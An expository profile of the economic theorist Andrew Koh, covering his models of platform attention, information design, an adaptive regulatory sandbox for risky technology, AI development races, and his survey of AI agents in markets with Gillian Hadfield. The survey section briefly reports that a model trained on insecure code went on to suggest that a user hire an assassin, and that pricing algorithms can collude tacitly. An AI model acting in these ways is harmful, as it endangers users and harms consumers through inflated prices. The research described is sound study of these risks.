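# Andrew Koh: economic theorist of information, technology and AI agents

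## Education, the MIT doctorate and current posts

Andrew Koh is an economic theorist. He builds mathematical models of situations in which the outcome for each person or firm depends on what the others do, and in his recent work some of the participants are AI systems. As of December 2026 he is an assistant professor of economics at Columbia University and also works at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. His papers ask how online platforms hold attention, how a government might regulate a technology whose dangers nobody can yet measure, and what becomes of markets and firms when AI agents enter them. (An AI agent here means an AI system that plans and carries out long tasks with little direct human oversight.)

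Koh's post at Columbia is better documented than the one at Google DeepMind. Columbia University's *Arts and Sciences Welcomes 26 New Full-Time Faculty* (2026), published on September 8, lists Koh among the tenure-track hires. It describes a specialist in game theory, the mathematics of interdependent choices, whose interests include "mechanism design to align the behavior and preferences of strategic AI agents". The evidence for the DeepMind post is the title page of *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), dated October 31, which gives Google DeepMind as the shared affiliation and adds Columbia for Koh in a footnote. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), dated ten weeks earlier, lists only Columbia for Koh.

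MIT (2026) also publishes a list of the jobs its economics doctoral candidates took, and one entry reads "Deepmind----Columbia University". The list gives no names, so the entry cannot be confirmed as Koh's. Other entries in the same format put a first, temporary job before the dashes and a university post after them, so this one is consistent with Koh working temporarily at DeepMind before taking a post at Columbia.

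### From Cambridge to MIT

According to the CV he prepared for the academic job market (Koh, 2025), Koh studied economics at Cambridge from 2017 to 2020. He took first-class honours throughout, finished first in a cohort of 160 and won the Adam Smith Prize for the year's best economics dissertation. He then spent a year at Oxford on a full scholarship from Jesus College, where he earned an MSc in mathematical sciences with distinction, focusing on probability theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging finite structures). He uses this mathematics in his later papers, several of which model an economy as a network and analyse what happens as the network grows very large.

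According to an earlier CV, from June 2023, Koh was a research assistant in 2019 to Matthew Elliott at Cambridge and Lim Kian Guan at Singapore Management University, and in 2021 to Alessandro Bonatti and Dirk Bergemann at MIT's Sloan School of Management.

Koh's job with Elliott led to a paper they wrote with Jun Chen, *Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age*, which the *Journal of Economic Theory* published in 2023. In their model, each firm holds a bundle of capabilities, each market rewards some bundle, and firms can merge or split. As markets come to value more of the same capabilities, such as the ability to process very large datasets, the size of the largest firm jumps in every stable arrangement of the industry. This offers one explanation of why technology companies acquired so many unrelated businesses. According to Koh's *Research Statement* of October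 2025, the chief economist of the European Commission's competition department cited the paper in a 2022 speech on platform mergers.

Koh began the doctorate at MIT in 2021. He worked as a teaching assistant in financial mathematics, introductory microeconomics and economic modeling, and by 2025 he had refereed for ten journals. His CV gives the dissertation title as "Essays on Learning and Games" and names four economists under the single heading of committee and references:

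- Stephen Morris of MIT studies games in which the players know different things. With Bergemann he wrote *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information*, which appears in the reference list of *Attention Capture*, one of Koh's doctoral papers. It asks what an analyst can predict about a game without knowing exactly what each player has learned.
- Drew Fudenberg of MIT studies how people learn to play games. His *Working Papers* page runs from a 1988 theory of learning and experimentation, written with David Kreps, to 2026 papers on limited memory and on people who reason from a wrong picture of the world.
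- Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, is best known for work on institutions and technology. He has also studied how buyers learn from one another's reviews.
- Elliott, at Cambridge, works on networks and market power.

Since the heading covers both roles, Elliott may have written a reference without sitting on the committee.

In *Balanced Social Learning*, Koh and Ricky Li study how people with different tastes learn from those who chose before them. If early reviews quickly push everyone toward one product, too few people try the others, and buyers who would have preferred a different product never find it. Slower learning can therefore produce a better result in the long run. In his research statement, Koh presents this as running counter to a 2022 paper by Acemoglu, one of his teachers, and three co-authors.

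Koh completed the doctorate on the schedule given in the 2025 CV, which expected completion in June 2026. MIT's *Honoring the graduates of 2026* (2026), the book for the May 28 commencement, lists Koh among the new doctors of philosophy, in economics. In 2023 Koh had not yet ruled out a joint degree in economics and statistics. The book gives the thesis title as "Essays in Economic Theory", which differs from the title on the CV. Either the title changed in the last months or the one on the CV was provisional.

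### What an economic theorist does

A theorist of this kind mostly works without data. He proves what must happen given what people want, what they know and what actions they can take. The conclusion depends on these assumptions, so a reader who doubts it can look for the assumption that fails.

Most of the proofs concern an **equilibrium**, a state in which no participant gains by changing behavior, given what the others do. If everyone drives on the right, nobody gains by moving to the left alone. Everyone driving on the left is also an equilibrium, and the definition does not determine which one occurs. Either is harmless on the roads, but in a bank, everyone leaving their money in and everyone rushing to withdraw can both be equilibria, and the second is much more harmful.

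Fudenberg and Koh apply the idea to a race between two firms. Each firm advances its technology until it decides to stop, and it cannot restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Development also risks a disaster that would permanently eliminate both firms' profits. The risk at any moment, λ, depends on the more advanced of the two technologies.

Suppose a firm treats its rival's technology as frozen at its present level. One more instant of development raises the firm's future profits at a certain proportional rate, and exposes all of them to loss at the rate λ. The firm should stop when the first rate has fallen to the second. Call that date τ. Now imagine both firms still running at τ. If one stops, the other sees it, faces a rival that really is frozen, and so stops too. Either firm can end the race by stopping, and each prefers that to any way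 of going on. No equilibrium therefore carries the technology past τ. (None stops short of the point a monopolist would choose, either.)

All of this depends on each firm seeing immediately when the other stops. If the news arrives with a random delay, each firm would prefer to stop second. If the news is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and disaster is certain. If it is fast enough and profits satisfy a technical condition, the firms stop in finite time in every equilibrium, and the expected overshoot past τ is at most proportional to the average delay.

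The assumption most open to challenge is probably that stopping is final, since a laboratory that pauses can hire again. Fudenberg and Koh answer that rebuilding teams and infrastructure may cost so much that a stop is irreversible in practice. If they are wrong, a firm learns much less from seeing its rival stop than it does in the model.

Each firm's choice of when to give up is a **stopping problem**, a decision about when to stop waiting or learning and act. Someone at a bus stop deciding whether to start walking faces one too. Stopping problems recur in Koh's doctoral papers, usually with a second party who wants the first to wait longer or act sooner.

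That second party often has no power except over information. **Information design** is the study of how someone who controls what others learn, and when, can shape what they do. A class will study for several evenings if the teacher says only that there will be a quiz this week, but perhaps only on Wednesday if the teacher says it is on Thursday. *Market Segmentation Through Information*, which Koh wrote with Elliott, Galeotti and a fourth author, studies an intermediary that knows what consumers like and decides how much of it to tell firms competing on price. Competition becomes fiercer or softer depending on what the intermediary reveals. In many standard models it can become so soft that the firms capture all the gains from trade, as a cartel would, without colluding.

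**Commitment** is the ability to bind oneself in advance to a plan one might later want to abandon. For example, a teacher announces an exam so that the class will study. Once the students have studied, the teacher would rather cancel the exam to avoid marking it. Students who foresee this will not study unless the teacher can make the exam unavoidable. Theorists often assume that designers have this power because it simplifies the mathematics. In his papers, Koh repeatedly asks whether the designer could manage without it.

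**Mechanism design**, the phrase in Columbia's announcement, means designing rules under which self-interested participants produce a result the designer wants. For example, a parent can have one child cut a cake and the other choose a piece first. This gives the first child a reason to cut fairly, and the parent does not need to know how much either child likes icing.

### Co-authors and the state of the papers

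Koh's 2025 CV lists fifteen papers, all co-authored. Economists usually list authors alphabetically, so the order of names doesn't show who contributed what. Koh's most frequent co-author is Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, an MIT classmate, who co-wrote five of the papers, including those on attention, persuasion and technology regulation that form the core of Koh's doctoral work.

Koh worked with Ricky Li and Kei Uzui, two students from the year below, on coordination problems such as bank runs. *Inertial Coordination Games* (Koh, Li and Uzui, 2024) models settings where past actions affect present conditions with a lag, as yesterday's withdrawals weaken a bank today, while each player privately learns how sound the bank was at the start. Long-run behavior depends on how fast the players learn. If the precision of their beliefs grows more slowly than the square of time, play settles on the risk-dominant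 action, roughly the one a player would pick with no idea what the others will do. If precision grows faster than that, a shock can feed on itself. With Uzui and Sanguanmoo, Koh also wrote *Informational Puts*, in which a policymaker stays quiet while people do what she wants and releases carefully chosen public news only when they begin to lose confidence.

Koh has also written with his advisers. *Speed vs Resilience in Contagion*, with Morris, finds that a habit or a panic spreads faster in networks where it is harder to start. Fudenberg became a co-author after Koh finished his doctorate. His list of papers includes *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, dated October 2026, and *Racing to Ruin*.

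Economics departments hire new PhDs in one yearly round. Each candidate leads with a single **job market paper**, which departments read and then hear presented. Koh's was *Robust Technology Regulation*, written with Sanguanmoo, and his 2025 CV listed no journal for it. A **revise and resubmit** is a journal's request that authors make the changes its referees asked for and send the paper back, with no guarantee of acceptance.

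A revise and resubmit does not guarantee publication in the same journal. Koh's 2023 CV listed *Market Segmentation Through Information* as a revise and resubmit at the *Journal of Political Economy*, but by October 2025 the authors had revised it for the *Review of Economic Studies*, which accepted it. Cambridge's repository now holds the accepted, peer-reviewed version. *Attention Capture* was at the revise-and-resubmit stage with the *Journal of Political Economy* in autumn 2025.

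*Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (2024), by Koh, Sanguanmoo and Weijie Zhong, is a working paper last revised in June 2026, according to Zhong's author page on RePEc, a database of economics research. Zhong was at Stanford when they wrote the paper, but the same page now lists Zhong in Columbia's economics department, which makes the two colleagues. *Informational Puts* and *Inertial Coordination Games* appeared as extended abstracts at the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation in 2024 and 2025. *An Economy of AI Agents*, a chapter with Gillian Hadfield, was forthcoming in a National Bureau of Economic Research handbook when Koh went on the job market.

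Koh has one journal article in print, a second accepted and a handbook chapter, with most of the remaining work in working papers. This is normal for a theorist a few months past the doctorate, since economics journals are slow and a paper may circulate for years before publication (*Attention Capture* first appeared in September 2022). Koh's research topics have changed more quickly. In June 2023 Koh listed game theory, finance, industrial organization and the theory of statistics and machine learning as interests, but not AI policy or AI agents. The papers dated 2026 are about firms staffed by AI and about races toward a technology that might destroy the firms building it.

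## Doctoral research on attention, persuasion and technology regulation

Three of the papers Koh wrote at MIT analyse stopping problems, in which someone must decide when to stop. The decision-maker may be a user of an online platform, a jury waiting for evidence, or a firm developing a technology that could turn out to be dangerous.

### How long a platform can hold a user

Advertising brought in 97% of Facebook's revenue and 81% of Google's in the first quarter of 2022, so both companies profit from extra attention. In *Attention Capture*, Koh and Sanguanmoo ask how much attention a platform can get solely by controlling information. In their model, a user wants more information before making a decision but would rather not spend long watching, mainly because they could be doing something else. The platform chooses a rule for what to reveal and when. The user knows the rule and, after every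 message, either keeps watching or makes the decision and leaves.

In an example with invented numbers, a user must guess which of two equally likely statements is true. The user gains 1 from a right guess and 0 from a wrong one, and loses 0.05 for each period of attention. Guessing immediately is worth 0.5 on average and knowing the answer is worth 1, so full information is worth 0.5, which equals the loss from ten periods of attention. No design can hold the user's attention longer than that on average, because the user would do better to guess at the start.

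Revealing the answer with probability 0.1 each period reaches the limit. The wait averages ten periods and lowers the user's utility by 0.5, which equals the value of the answer, so the user gains nothing on net. Leaving doesn't become more attractive with time. A user who has heard nothing after 20 periods, as about 12% will, still has 50–50 beliefs, expects to wait ten more periods, and is indifferent between staying and leaving.

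The platform could instead promise the answer at period 10 for certain. The average wait is the same and the user again gains nothing. If each extra period is worth more to the platform than the one before, it prefers the random design, which keeps a few users for a very long time. If each extra period is worth less, it prefers the fixed date. Marketing researchers often assume that the value of a user's time on the platform accelerates at first and then flattens. In that case, the best design divides time into blocks. The user learns nothing during a block, and at its end either gets the answer or faces another block. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare the blocks to the unskippable advertisements on YouTube and Spotify.

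Silence can also be useful to the platform. A user who begins 80% sure of the answer will watch for only four periods on average. But if the platform confirms the likely answer more readily than the unlikely one, each silent period makes the user less sure, and so willing to watch longer to find out. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that designs of this general kind can produce any pattern of viewing times that is achievable through information. These designs never let uncertainty fall while the user watches, and they reveal everything at the moment the user stops.

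The platform can make its promise of an answer at period 10 credible, even without the power to commit, by giving hints along the way. Without hints, a user at period 9 would still wait up to ten more periods for the answer, so the platform would gain by announcing a fresh ten-period wait. A user who foresees this will not start. In the illustration, the platform releases just enough information for the user to be 75% sure of one statement or the other by period 5. Certainty is then worth only five more periods of waiting, which are all that remain. If the platform then tried to postpone the answer, the user would guess and leave, and the platform cannot take back the hints to prevent this.

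Koh lists two further results in the draft current in October 2025. The platform needs only cheap talk, meaning costless messages that need not be truthful. It can also encode its messages so that only someone who saw the earlier ones can read the later ones, so people can't leave and come back for the answer.

The weakest assumption is probably that the platform is the user's only source. A rival that revealed the answer in period 1 would end the arrangement. The user also understands the rule perfectly, so never expects to lose by watching. Someone who overestimates the chance that the next video will be worth it could lose a lot. Saeedi, Shen and Shourideh have since studied users whose starting beliefs differ from the platform's. Much scrolling also isn't a search for an answer. Koh and Sanguanmoo partly address this in an extension where the user enjoys suspense, like a sports fan who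 stops watching once one team is far ahead.

Hebert and Zhong (2022), in *Engagement Maximization*, found the same pattern in a different model, where the user has a limited capacity to process information. The platform should send rare but decisive signals and keep the user as uncertain as at the start until one arrives. It does not need to commit to this strategy in advance.

### When the designer also cares about the decision

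In *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping*, Koh and colleagues let the designer care about both the timing of a decision and the choice itself, unlike a platform that sells only advertising space, which does not care what its users conclude. In the leading example, a prosecutor controls the investigation, wants a conviction and may also want a long trial. The jury wants the right verdict and dislikes waiting.

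Some more invented numbers show the conflict. The chance of guilt is 30%, and the jury convicts if it is at least 50% sure of guilt. A prosecutor who cares only about convictions should clear some of the innocent defendants and leave the jury exactly 50% sure that each of the others is guilty. The jury then convicts 60% of the time. But it is right only 70% of the time, as it would be if it acquitted everyone, so it gains nothing from the investigation and will not wait for it. If the prosecutor clears more of the innocent, so that the jury is 60% sure of guilt when it convicts, convictions fall to 50% and the jury is right 80% of the time. If the jury will wait one period for each 5-percentage-point gain in accuracy, it will now wait two periods on average. With full disclosure it would wait six, but convictions would fall to 30%.

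The kind of evidence a prosecutor should look for depends on how they value trial length and conviction together. A prosecutor who most values long trials that end in conviction should look for an alibi, because each day without one makes guilt seem more likely. One who wants early convictions should look for a fingerprint, which settles the case as soon as it is found.

Koh and colleagues make such problems solvable by showing that the designer can stay silent until it is time to act, and then recommend an action. The only remaining condition is that, at each date, a person who has heard nothing must expect to do at least as well by waiting as by acting on what they infer from the silence. This simplification lets a computer find the best strategy efficiently, whereas the number of strategies to check would otherwise grow exponentially with the number of dates. They also find that the designer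 can make people wait by promising later news, but cannot use such a promise to make them hurry, because someone who already has the news can still delay.

The part about commitment responds to *Moving the Goalposts* (2020), by Jeffrey Ely and Martin Szydlowski, in which an employer knows how hard a task is and wants the employee to keep working on it. The employer first makes the employee optimistic that the task is easy, and admits that it is hard only once the employee has done enough work for finishing to be worthwhile. While the employee waits for promised news, the employer is tempted to withhold it to get more work. Koh says the new result disproves a conjecture of Ely and Szydlowski, since commitment to future disclosures is unnecessary whatever the two parties want. The employer can release the news gradually instead of in one sudden announcement, so that the employee is always close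 to quitting and would quit if the news were delayed. The employee stops at the same times, with the same probabilities, as under the original plan.

The designer still has to carry out the next disclosure as announced, but doesn't need to make promises about later ones. The proof is also exact only for a finite number of dates. With infinitely many, Koh and colleagues can get as close as they like to a plan the designer would never want to revise, but in August 2024 they listed the exact continuous-time version as an open question.

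### The adaptive sandbox

Koh's job market paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), models a firm that develops a technology step by step and cannot go back. The firm decides when to stop, but a regulator can impose taxes and prohibitions. The technology is either beneficial, so that more is better, or harmful, so that more is worse. Firm and regulator start with the same estimate of the odds, and both learn along the way, the firm at least as much as the regulator. The firm is also more willing to take risks, perhaps because it bears only part of the harm, takes an outsized share of the gains, or fears a rival.

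The regulator can choose any schedule of taxes, subsidies and limits, and can revise it as her own evidence comes in. She doesn't know what the firm will learn, how quickly it will learn it, or how much risk it will tolerate.

In the adaptive sandbox, the regulator sets a limit on development by working out when she would stop if she ran the project herself with only her own evidence. Below the limit, further development does not change what the firm pays. Beyond it, she forbids development. The limit moves out if her evidence becomes more favourable and in if it worsens.

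Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule robust if no other rule has a better worst case. If the firm learns nothing the regulator does not know, no rule can beat the regulator's own stopping plan, so no rule can guarantee more than the value of that plan. The sandbox guarantees that value whatever the firm learns. If the firm goes all the way to the limit, the result is what the regulator would have chosen. If the firm stops earlier, it has seen something bad enough to make it stop even though it is less cautious than the regulator, so she would also have wanted to stop had she seen it. Anything extra the firm learns can therefore only help her. Because she sets the limit without reference to the firm's attitude to risk, the guarantee holds even if she is wrong about that attitude.

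Infinitely many other rules offer the same guarantee. One of them has the same limit but pays the firm a bonus for each step toward it. Koh and Sanguanmoo choose among these rules by asking whether one dominates another, meaning that it is at least as good for the regulator however the firm learns and whatever its attitude to risk, and better in some cases. The sandbox dominates every other rule that has the full guarantee and does not keep switching between penalties and rewards. Those other rules all reward the firm for continuing, and a firm that expects a bonus will ignore some bad news.

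A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never has reason to replace it partway through. Under the sandbox, a firm can't win softer terms by stopping early, because the regulator infers from the early stop that the technology has already gone as far as she would want. If the firm reaches the limit, she keeps the limit in place because the firm may be only slightly optimistic. With a finite number of technology levels, the sandbox is the only time-consistent rule with the full guarantee.

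Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge that the test is weak. It requires only that no replacement be at least as good in every possible case and better in some. A regulator who came to believe the firm's good news could still expect to gain by lifting the limit, and the theorem does not prevent her from doing so.

### Why a tax can fail

Economists tend to prefer taxes to limits. A regulator could set a linear tax, a fixed amount per unit of technology, high enough that the firm would stop at the right point if it learned nothing. But this tax causes problems if the firm learns by waiting for something to go wrong.

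If 10 of 100 technologies are harmful, and accidents or failed tests have exposed five of them, 95 are still running. Each remaining firm's confidence that its technology is safe has risen from 90% to about 95%. That may be enough for a firm to develop its technology further, though not for the more cautious regulator. The five remaining harmful technologies are then more advanced and can do more damage. If nothing else goes wrong for a while, confidence rises again, and the firms take another step. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism. All the safe technologies are fully developed, but some harmful ones are developed much too far.

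They prove that this is the worst case for a wide class of taxes, using methods from the earlier papers. They imagine an adversary who feeds the firm information in the way that most harms the regulator. Once the firm passes the point where it would have stopped without news, the adversary keeps it indifferent at every step, much as the platform does with its user.

A small difference in caution can cause very large losses. In one example, the technology makes consumption grow exponentially if it is safe and shrink at the same rate if it is harmful. Koh and Sanguanmoo measure caution by a standard coefficient of risk aversion and set the regulator's at 2. As the technology's potential scale grows, the regulator's worst-case payoff levels off at about −3 if the firm's coefficient is 1.6, but falls without bound if it is 1.4.

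These calculations assume that the regulator learns nothing more and that the tax leaves the firm more willing than the regulator to take risks. The general result, that any rule without a hard limit can go arbitrarily wrong, also requires the possible harm to outgrow the possible benefit without bound as the technology advances. That is plausible for engineered pathogens but much less so for a new type of insurance. Koh does not always favour limits. *Prices and Symmetries*, a paper with Pedro Martinez-Bruera about harms that spread through a network of firms, finds that linear taxes beat quotas when shocks to the network are symmetric.

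### Drug trials, finance and AI

The closest real-world counterpart is the American system of drug trials. A company tests a drug in phases, each on more people. It can give up at any time, and the Food and Drug Administration can refuse to let it continue after each phase. Critics complain that the agency is too strict. Koh and Sanguanmoo answer that their results concern the form of regulation, a limit that moves with evidence, not where that limit should be.

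The word "sandbox" comes from finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority proposed a sandbox in 2015 that would let firms test new products for six months without the usual regulatory burden. Sandboxes in other countries capped the number of customers or the volume of deposits, and by 2020 regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had some version. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite an estimate that the British sandbox helped new firms raise 15% more capital.

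That figure doesn't show whether the public gained. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, found evidence that sandboxes benefit participating firms, but no available evidence on whether those firms' innovations help anyone else or how sandboxes have affected regulation more broadly. Allen also complains that regulators became "cheerleaders and sponsors" for the firms they selected. Koh and Sanguanmoo reply that such sandboxes in effect paid firms to continue, which their dominance result implies is a mistake.

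This is a fair diagnosis of the incentives, but it answers only part of the complaint. The regulator in the model, unlike a cheerleader, wants what is good for society. A financial sandbox also typically relaxes existing rules for firms that apply to join, whereas the limit in the model binds its only firm. Evidence about the British scheme, good or bad, is therefore only loosely connected to the theorem.

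Koh and Sanguanmoo disagree with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has argued that the best way to make AI safe is to release it gradually and learn from experience. In their model, learning without a hard limit can leave society worse off than no learning. They note that some scientists at the frontier voice serious fears about AI but keep building it, which they consider consistent with weak optimism. This behavior is equally consistent with competition in which each laboratory expects the others to go ahead anyway.

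They see AI as harder to regulate than drugs because it is unclear what anyone will learn from the next model about the safety of later ones. A regulator who only waits may learn very little, so they suggest that she fund her own research. They leave the questions of how much to spend, and on what, to future work.

### What the regulator must observe and enforce

To use the sandbox, the regulator need not know the firm's private beliefs, but she must be able to measure how far the technology has advanced and stop it at the limit. In a drug trial she can count patients. For AI, Koh and Sanguanmoo mention the thresholds that European and American regulators have placed on training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. If a laboratory finds a way to get more capability from the same compute, such a threshold no longer limits capability. In an extension, they allow technology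 to advance along several dimensions at once, with a boundary across all of them, but only for a regulator who does not learn, and she would still have to measure each dimension.

The assumption that technology never goes backward is more convincing for knowledge than for products. In the September 2024 version, Koh and Sanguanmoo gave the example of bombs, which people cannot forget how to build. But a company can withdraw a chatbot, and a regulator who can order it to do so has less need to stop the company in advance. Koh and Sanguanmoo reply that adoption can lock a technology in, and that a developer cannot recall model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) after releasing them.

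Koh and Sanguanmoo argue that letting firms proceed and holding them liable for any harm works only once the technology has advanced far enough to reveal whether it is harmful, and by then the damage may be done. They also respond to the objection that planning for the worst case is too strict. If the regulator learns quickly, her limit soon adjusts and little is lost. If she learns slowly, rules without a limit expose her to enormous losses, and even a regulator who maximizes her average payoff would impose one, provided she regards a wide enough range of cases as possible. Neither argument covers regulators who learn at a moderate pace or have good reason to rule out the worst cases, and they could lose a substantial amount by being cautious.

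Enforcement is harder still when several countries are involved, because a limit in one country would not stop a developer in another. The model has one firm and one regulator, and it represents an arms race only by making that firm more willing to take risks. Koh and Sanguanmoo accept that political feasibility and international coordination could prevent regulators from using the adaptive sandbox, and they do not say which rule would then be best.

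## "An Economy of AI Agents", written with Gillian Hadfield

Koh held three fellowships connected with AI or the long-run future before he finished his doctorate, according to his CV (Koh, 2025). The Forethought Foundation, which supported academic research on how to do the most good, gave him a Global Priorities Fellowship from 2021 to 2023. He was a winter research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2023, and the payments company Stripe gave him an Economics of AI Fellowship in 2025.

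Gillian Hadfield, an economist and lawyer, is a professor of AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University. Much of her work is about the legal rules that markets depend on. She advised OpenAI on policy from 2018 to 2023. There seems to be no public account of how she and Koh came to write together.

### Two doctoral-era papers on AI

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) starts from the observation that AI systems learn from records of work, and that work produces more records. In the model, either people or machines can do any task, and whichever is cheaper does it. Each task yields data as a by-product, which never wears out and makes machines better at that task, so workers are in effect training the machines that replace them.

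Whether machines eventually take over every task depends on how readily buyers switch between tasks when relative prices change (σ) and how strongly data raises the productivity of machines (η). If σ is no greater than 1/η, automation is complete in the long run.

For example, suppose η is 0.5 and machines already do two tasks, one of which has four times as much data as the other. Machines are then twice as productive at the data-rich task, so it costs half as much. If σ is 1, buyers buy twice as much of it as of the other, and it gains data twice as fast, which is too slow to keep a fourfold lead, so the other task catches up. If σ is 3, buyers buy eight times as much and the lead grows. Capital then concentrates in a few data-rich tasks, and people keep doing some of the others.

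Under full automation, wages rise for a while and then stagnate, but under partial automation they grow without limit. Full automation is also slow if the stock of capital is fixed, because people remain cheaper than machines for a long tail of tasks that machines could do.

If data from one task also helps with others, and chains of such links connect the whole economy, automation becomes complete whatever σ and η are. Even so, a few sectors may be automated for a long time while the rest of the economy still relies on labor. Firms also collect the wrong mix of data, because none of them accounts for how its data benefits everyone else.

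When Farboodi and colleagues let the economy in their model accumulate capital, output becomes infinite in finite time while long-run wages stagnate. Infinite output is impossible in a real economy, so some assumption must fail before then. One candidate is that data never loses its value.

Koh's other paper on the subject, *Memory Correlated Equilibrium*, written with Sanguanmoo, is about players who forget. Game theorists usually assume that players remember everything they have seen. A well-known exception is the problem of the absent-minded driver, who must take the second exit to get home but can't remember whether he has already passed the first. An AI system may often be in this position, because its operators can wipe its memory or run many copies of it.

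Koh describes the framework as an ordinary game combined with a "memory structure", which gives each player private clues about where they are in the game. The clues can be random and correlated. He and Sanguanmoo show that equilibria generally exist and give an efficient procedure for finding all the outcomes those equilibria can produce. A designer could then choose what players remember, much as the platform in *Attention Capture* chooses what a user learns. In October 2025 Koh and Sanguanmoo were sharing the draft only on request, so outsiders could not easily check the proofs.

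Information is hard to sell because buyers can't judge it before seeing it and needn't pay once they have. *Conditional Recall* (2025), by other researchers, proposes that AI agents could get around this. A buyer's agent could inspect the information and commit to forgetting it if there is no deal.

### Whether AI agents fit the textbook

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) ask what happens to economic theory when some participants in the economy are AI. They wrote the chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference at Stanford in September 2025 and revised it that December. It is a survey, with no model or data of its own. Its firmest claims come from other people's papers, and much of the rest lists questions for economists.

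Textbook economics describes a person with stable preferences who picks the best available option. An AI agent seems to fit this description because developers train it to do well on some objective. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models behaved as if they were maximizing expected utility, the standard account of rational choice under risk.

Koh and Hadfield still resist treating AI agents as if they were the agents in existing economic models. Other experiments cast doubt on whether AI models have stable preferences. Small differences from human behavior may also grow when many agents respond to one another. A developer can't specify everything a system's objective should include, just as the parties to a contract can't provide for every event. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it then suggested that a user with marital troubles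 hire an assassin.

The point about objectives will probably stay relevant the longest. In the September version, Hadfield and Koh also reported that the best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 33% better than guessing on tests of strategic reasoning. They dropped the figure in December, and much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4 Turbo. But better reasoning does not remove the problem of objectives, because an agent can be perfectly consistent and still buy the wrong things.

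### Agents that shop

Suppose a consumer has 100 to spend on two goods, each priced at 1, and values them equally, with utility equal to the square root of the product of the quantities. (This illustration is not from the chapter.) Buying 50 of each gives a utility of 50. If an agent mistakenly buys 70 of the first good and 30 of the second, utility falls to about 45.8. The consumer could have reached the same utility by splitting a budget of about 92 equally.

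If only one agent errs, prices don't change and only that agent's consumer is harmed. If every consumer's agent makes the same error, and shops hold 50 units of each good per consumer, the first good's price rises to 1.40 and the second's falls to 0.60, although people like the two equally. Consumers still end up with 50 of each, because shops have no more to sell.

The real loss comes when producers respond by making more of the first good. If either good costs 1 to make and producers can switch freely, prices return to 1 and producers make 70 of the first good and 30 of the second for each consumer. Each consumer's utility is then 45.8, and the mistake can't be detected from prices.

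Hadfield and Koh argue that agents' errors leave prices undistorted when each consumer is too small to move the market and the errors are independent and average to zero. If half the agents overspend on the first good and half on the second, prices stay at 1, though each household still loses 4.2.

Independence is the more doubtful condition, since many households may use the same agent. Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026) reported that Meta's Muse placed 53% of AI agent orders in data from Forter, a company that screens online payments for fraud. A bias in Muse could therefore shift a large share of agent purchases in the same direction. The figure does not show that Muse is biased, and its purchases also depend on what each user asks for.

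*Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) tests AI buyers in an artificial market where sellers can present the same fee in different ways. It evaluates the buyers by how much the consumer gains.

An agent's mistakes can also help consumers. In *Flexible Demand Manipulation*, Koh and his classmate Yifan Dai study a monopolist who sets a price after a platform has altered what buyers are willing to pay. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two buyers value a product at 10 and 4, and that it costs nothing to make. The monopolist charges 10, sells one unit and leaves neither buyer better off. If the second buyer's agent overrates the product and will pay 6, the monopolist earns more by selling two units at 6. The first buyer gains 4 and the second loses 2, so buyers gain 2 overall. Dai and Koh find that such manipulation can also do substantial harm.

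### Agents that set prices and bargain

Pricing algorithms that learn independently can end up setting prices above competitive levels. Hadfield and Koh cite evidence from simulations and German gasoline retailing. One proposed cause is too little experimentation. An algorithm undercuts its rival, happens to do badly, and stops undercutting, so it never learns that undercutting is usually profitable. If that is right, a regulator could lower prices by making algorithms experiment more.

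Hadfield and Koh want an explanation that does not depend on the details of any one algorithm, and they treat the question as open. They also raise the possibility that a developer could sell competing firms agents that are good at keeping prices high, so that the firms would collude without talking to each other.

On bargaining, Hadfield and Koh start from the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 point that a negotiator can gain by sending someone less eager for a deal. People with exactly the right degree of stubbornness are hard to find, but it may be easy to program an AI agent to have it. Suppose a deal is worth 40 to the two sides together. A buyer whose agent insists on at least 30 of that will get it if the seller's agent is flexible. If the seller's agent also insists on 30, there is no deal and both sides lose. They offer this "race to the bottom" as a possibility and do not estimate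 how likely it is.

Software also allows a kind of commitment that people can't easily make. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so a single meeting ends in mutual betrayal. Suppose instead that each side submits a program that can read the other's code. If both submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, cooperation is an equilibrium, because a side that switched to a different program would be betrayed. Hadfield and Koh take this result from a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz. The result requires each side to see the code the other will run, which companies that keep their models secret may not allow.

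### Search and the size of firms

Easier search should help people find better matches, but only if AI agents represent them well. In the September version, Hadfield and Koh described a model by Liang in which AI copies of people search through an unlimited population of other copies. If a good match depends on enough traits, small errors in the copies make this search worse than meeting just two people in person.

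The December version omits this discussion and refers readers to a companion chapter for the practical side of agents in markets. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect that, because of the same difficulty, people will use agents sooner where preferences are simple. A person selling a house, for example, mainly cares about price and speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the schools. They also warn that agents could cause congestion by making search easier, as when every job seeker's agent applies for every job.

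Hadfield and Koh then turn to the old question of why one giant company doesn't produce everything. Economists have answered that large organizations are hard to coordinate, that staff shirk, and that much of what people know is hard to pass on. Hadfield and Koh argue that these limits seem to come from human nature. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and a developer might be able to design them without an inclination to shirk.

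A firm that uses agents might also improve as it grows. In *Data-Driven Automation*, production generates data that makes later production cheaper. If one firm can keep its data and copy each improvement to all its agents, the largest producer may increase its lead. Hadfield and Koh also apply Koh's earlier model of mergers, in which the economy can jump from many specialists to a few conglomerates. In their September text, they added that large firms need not have market power, and that market power need not harm consumers.

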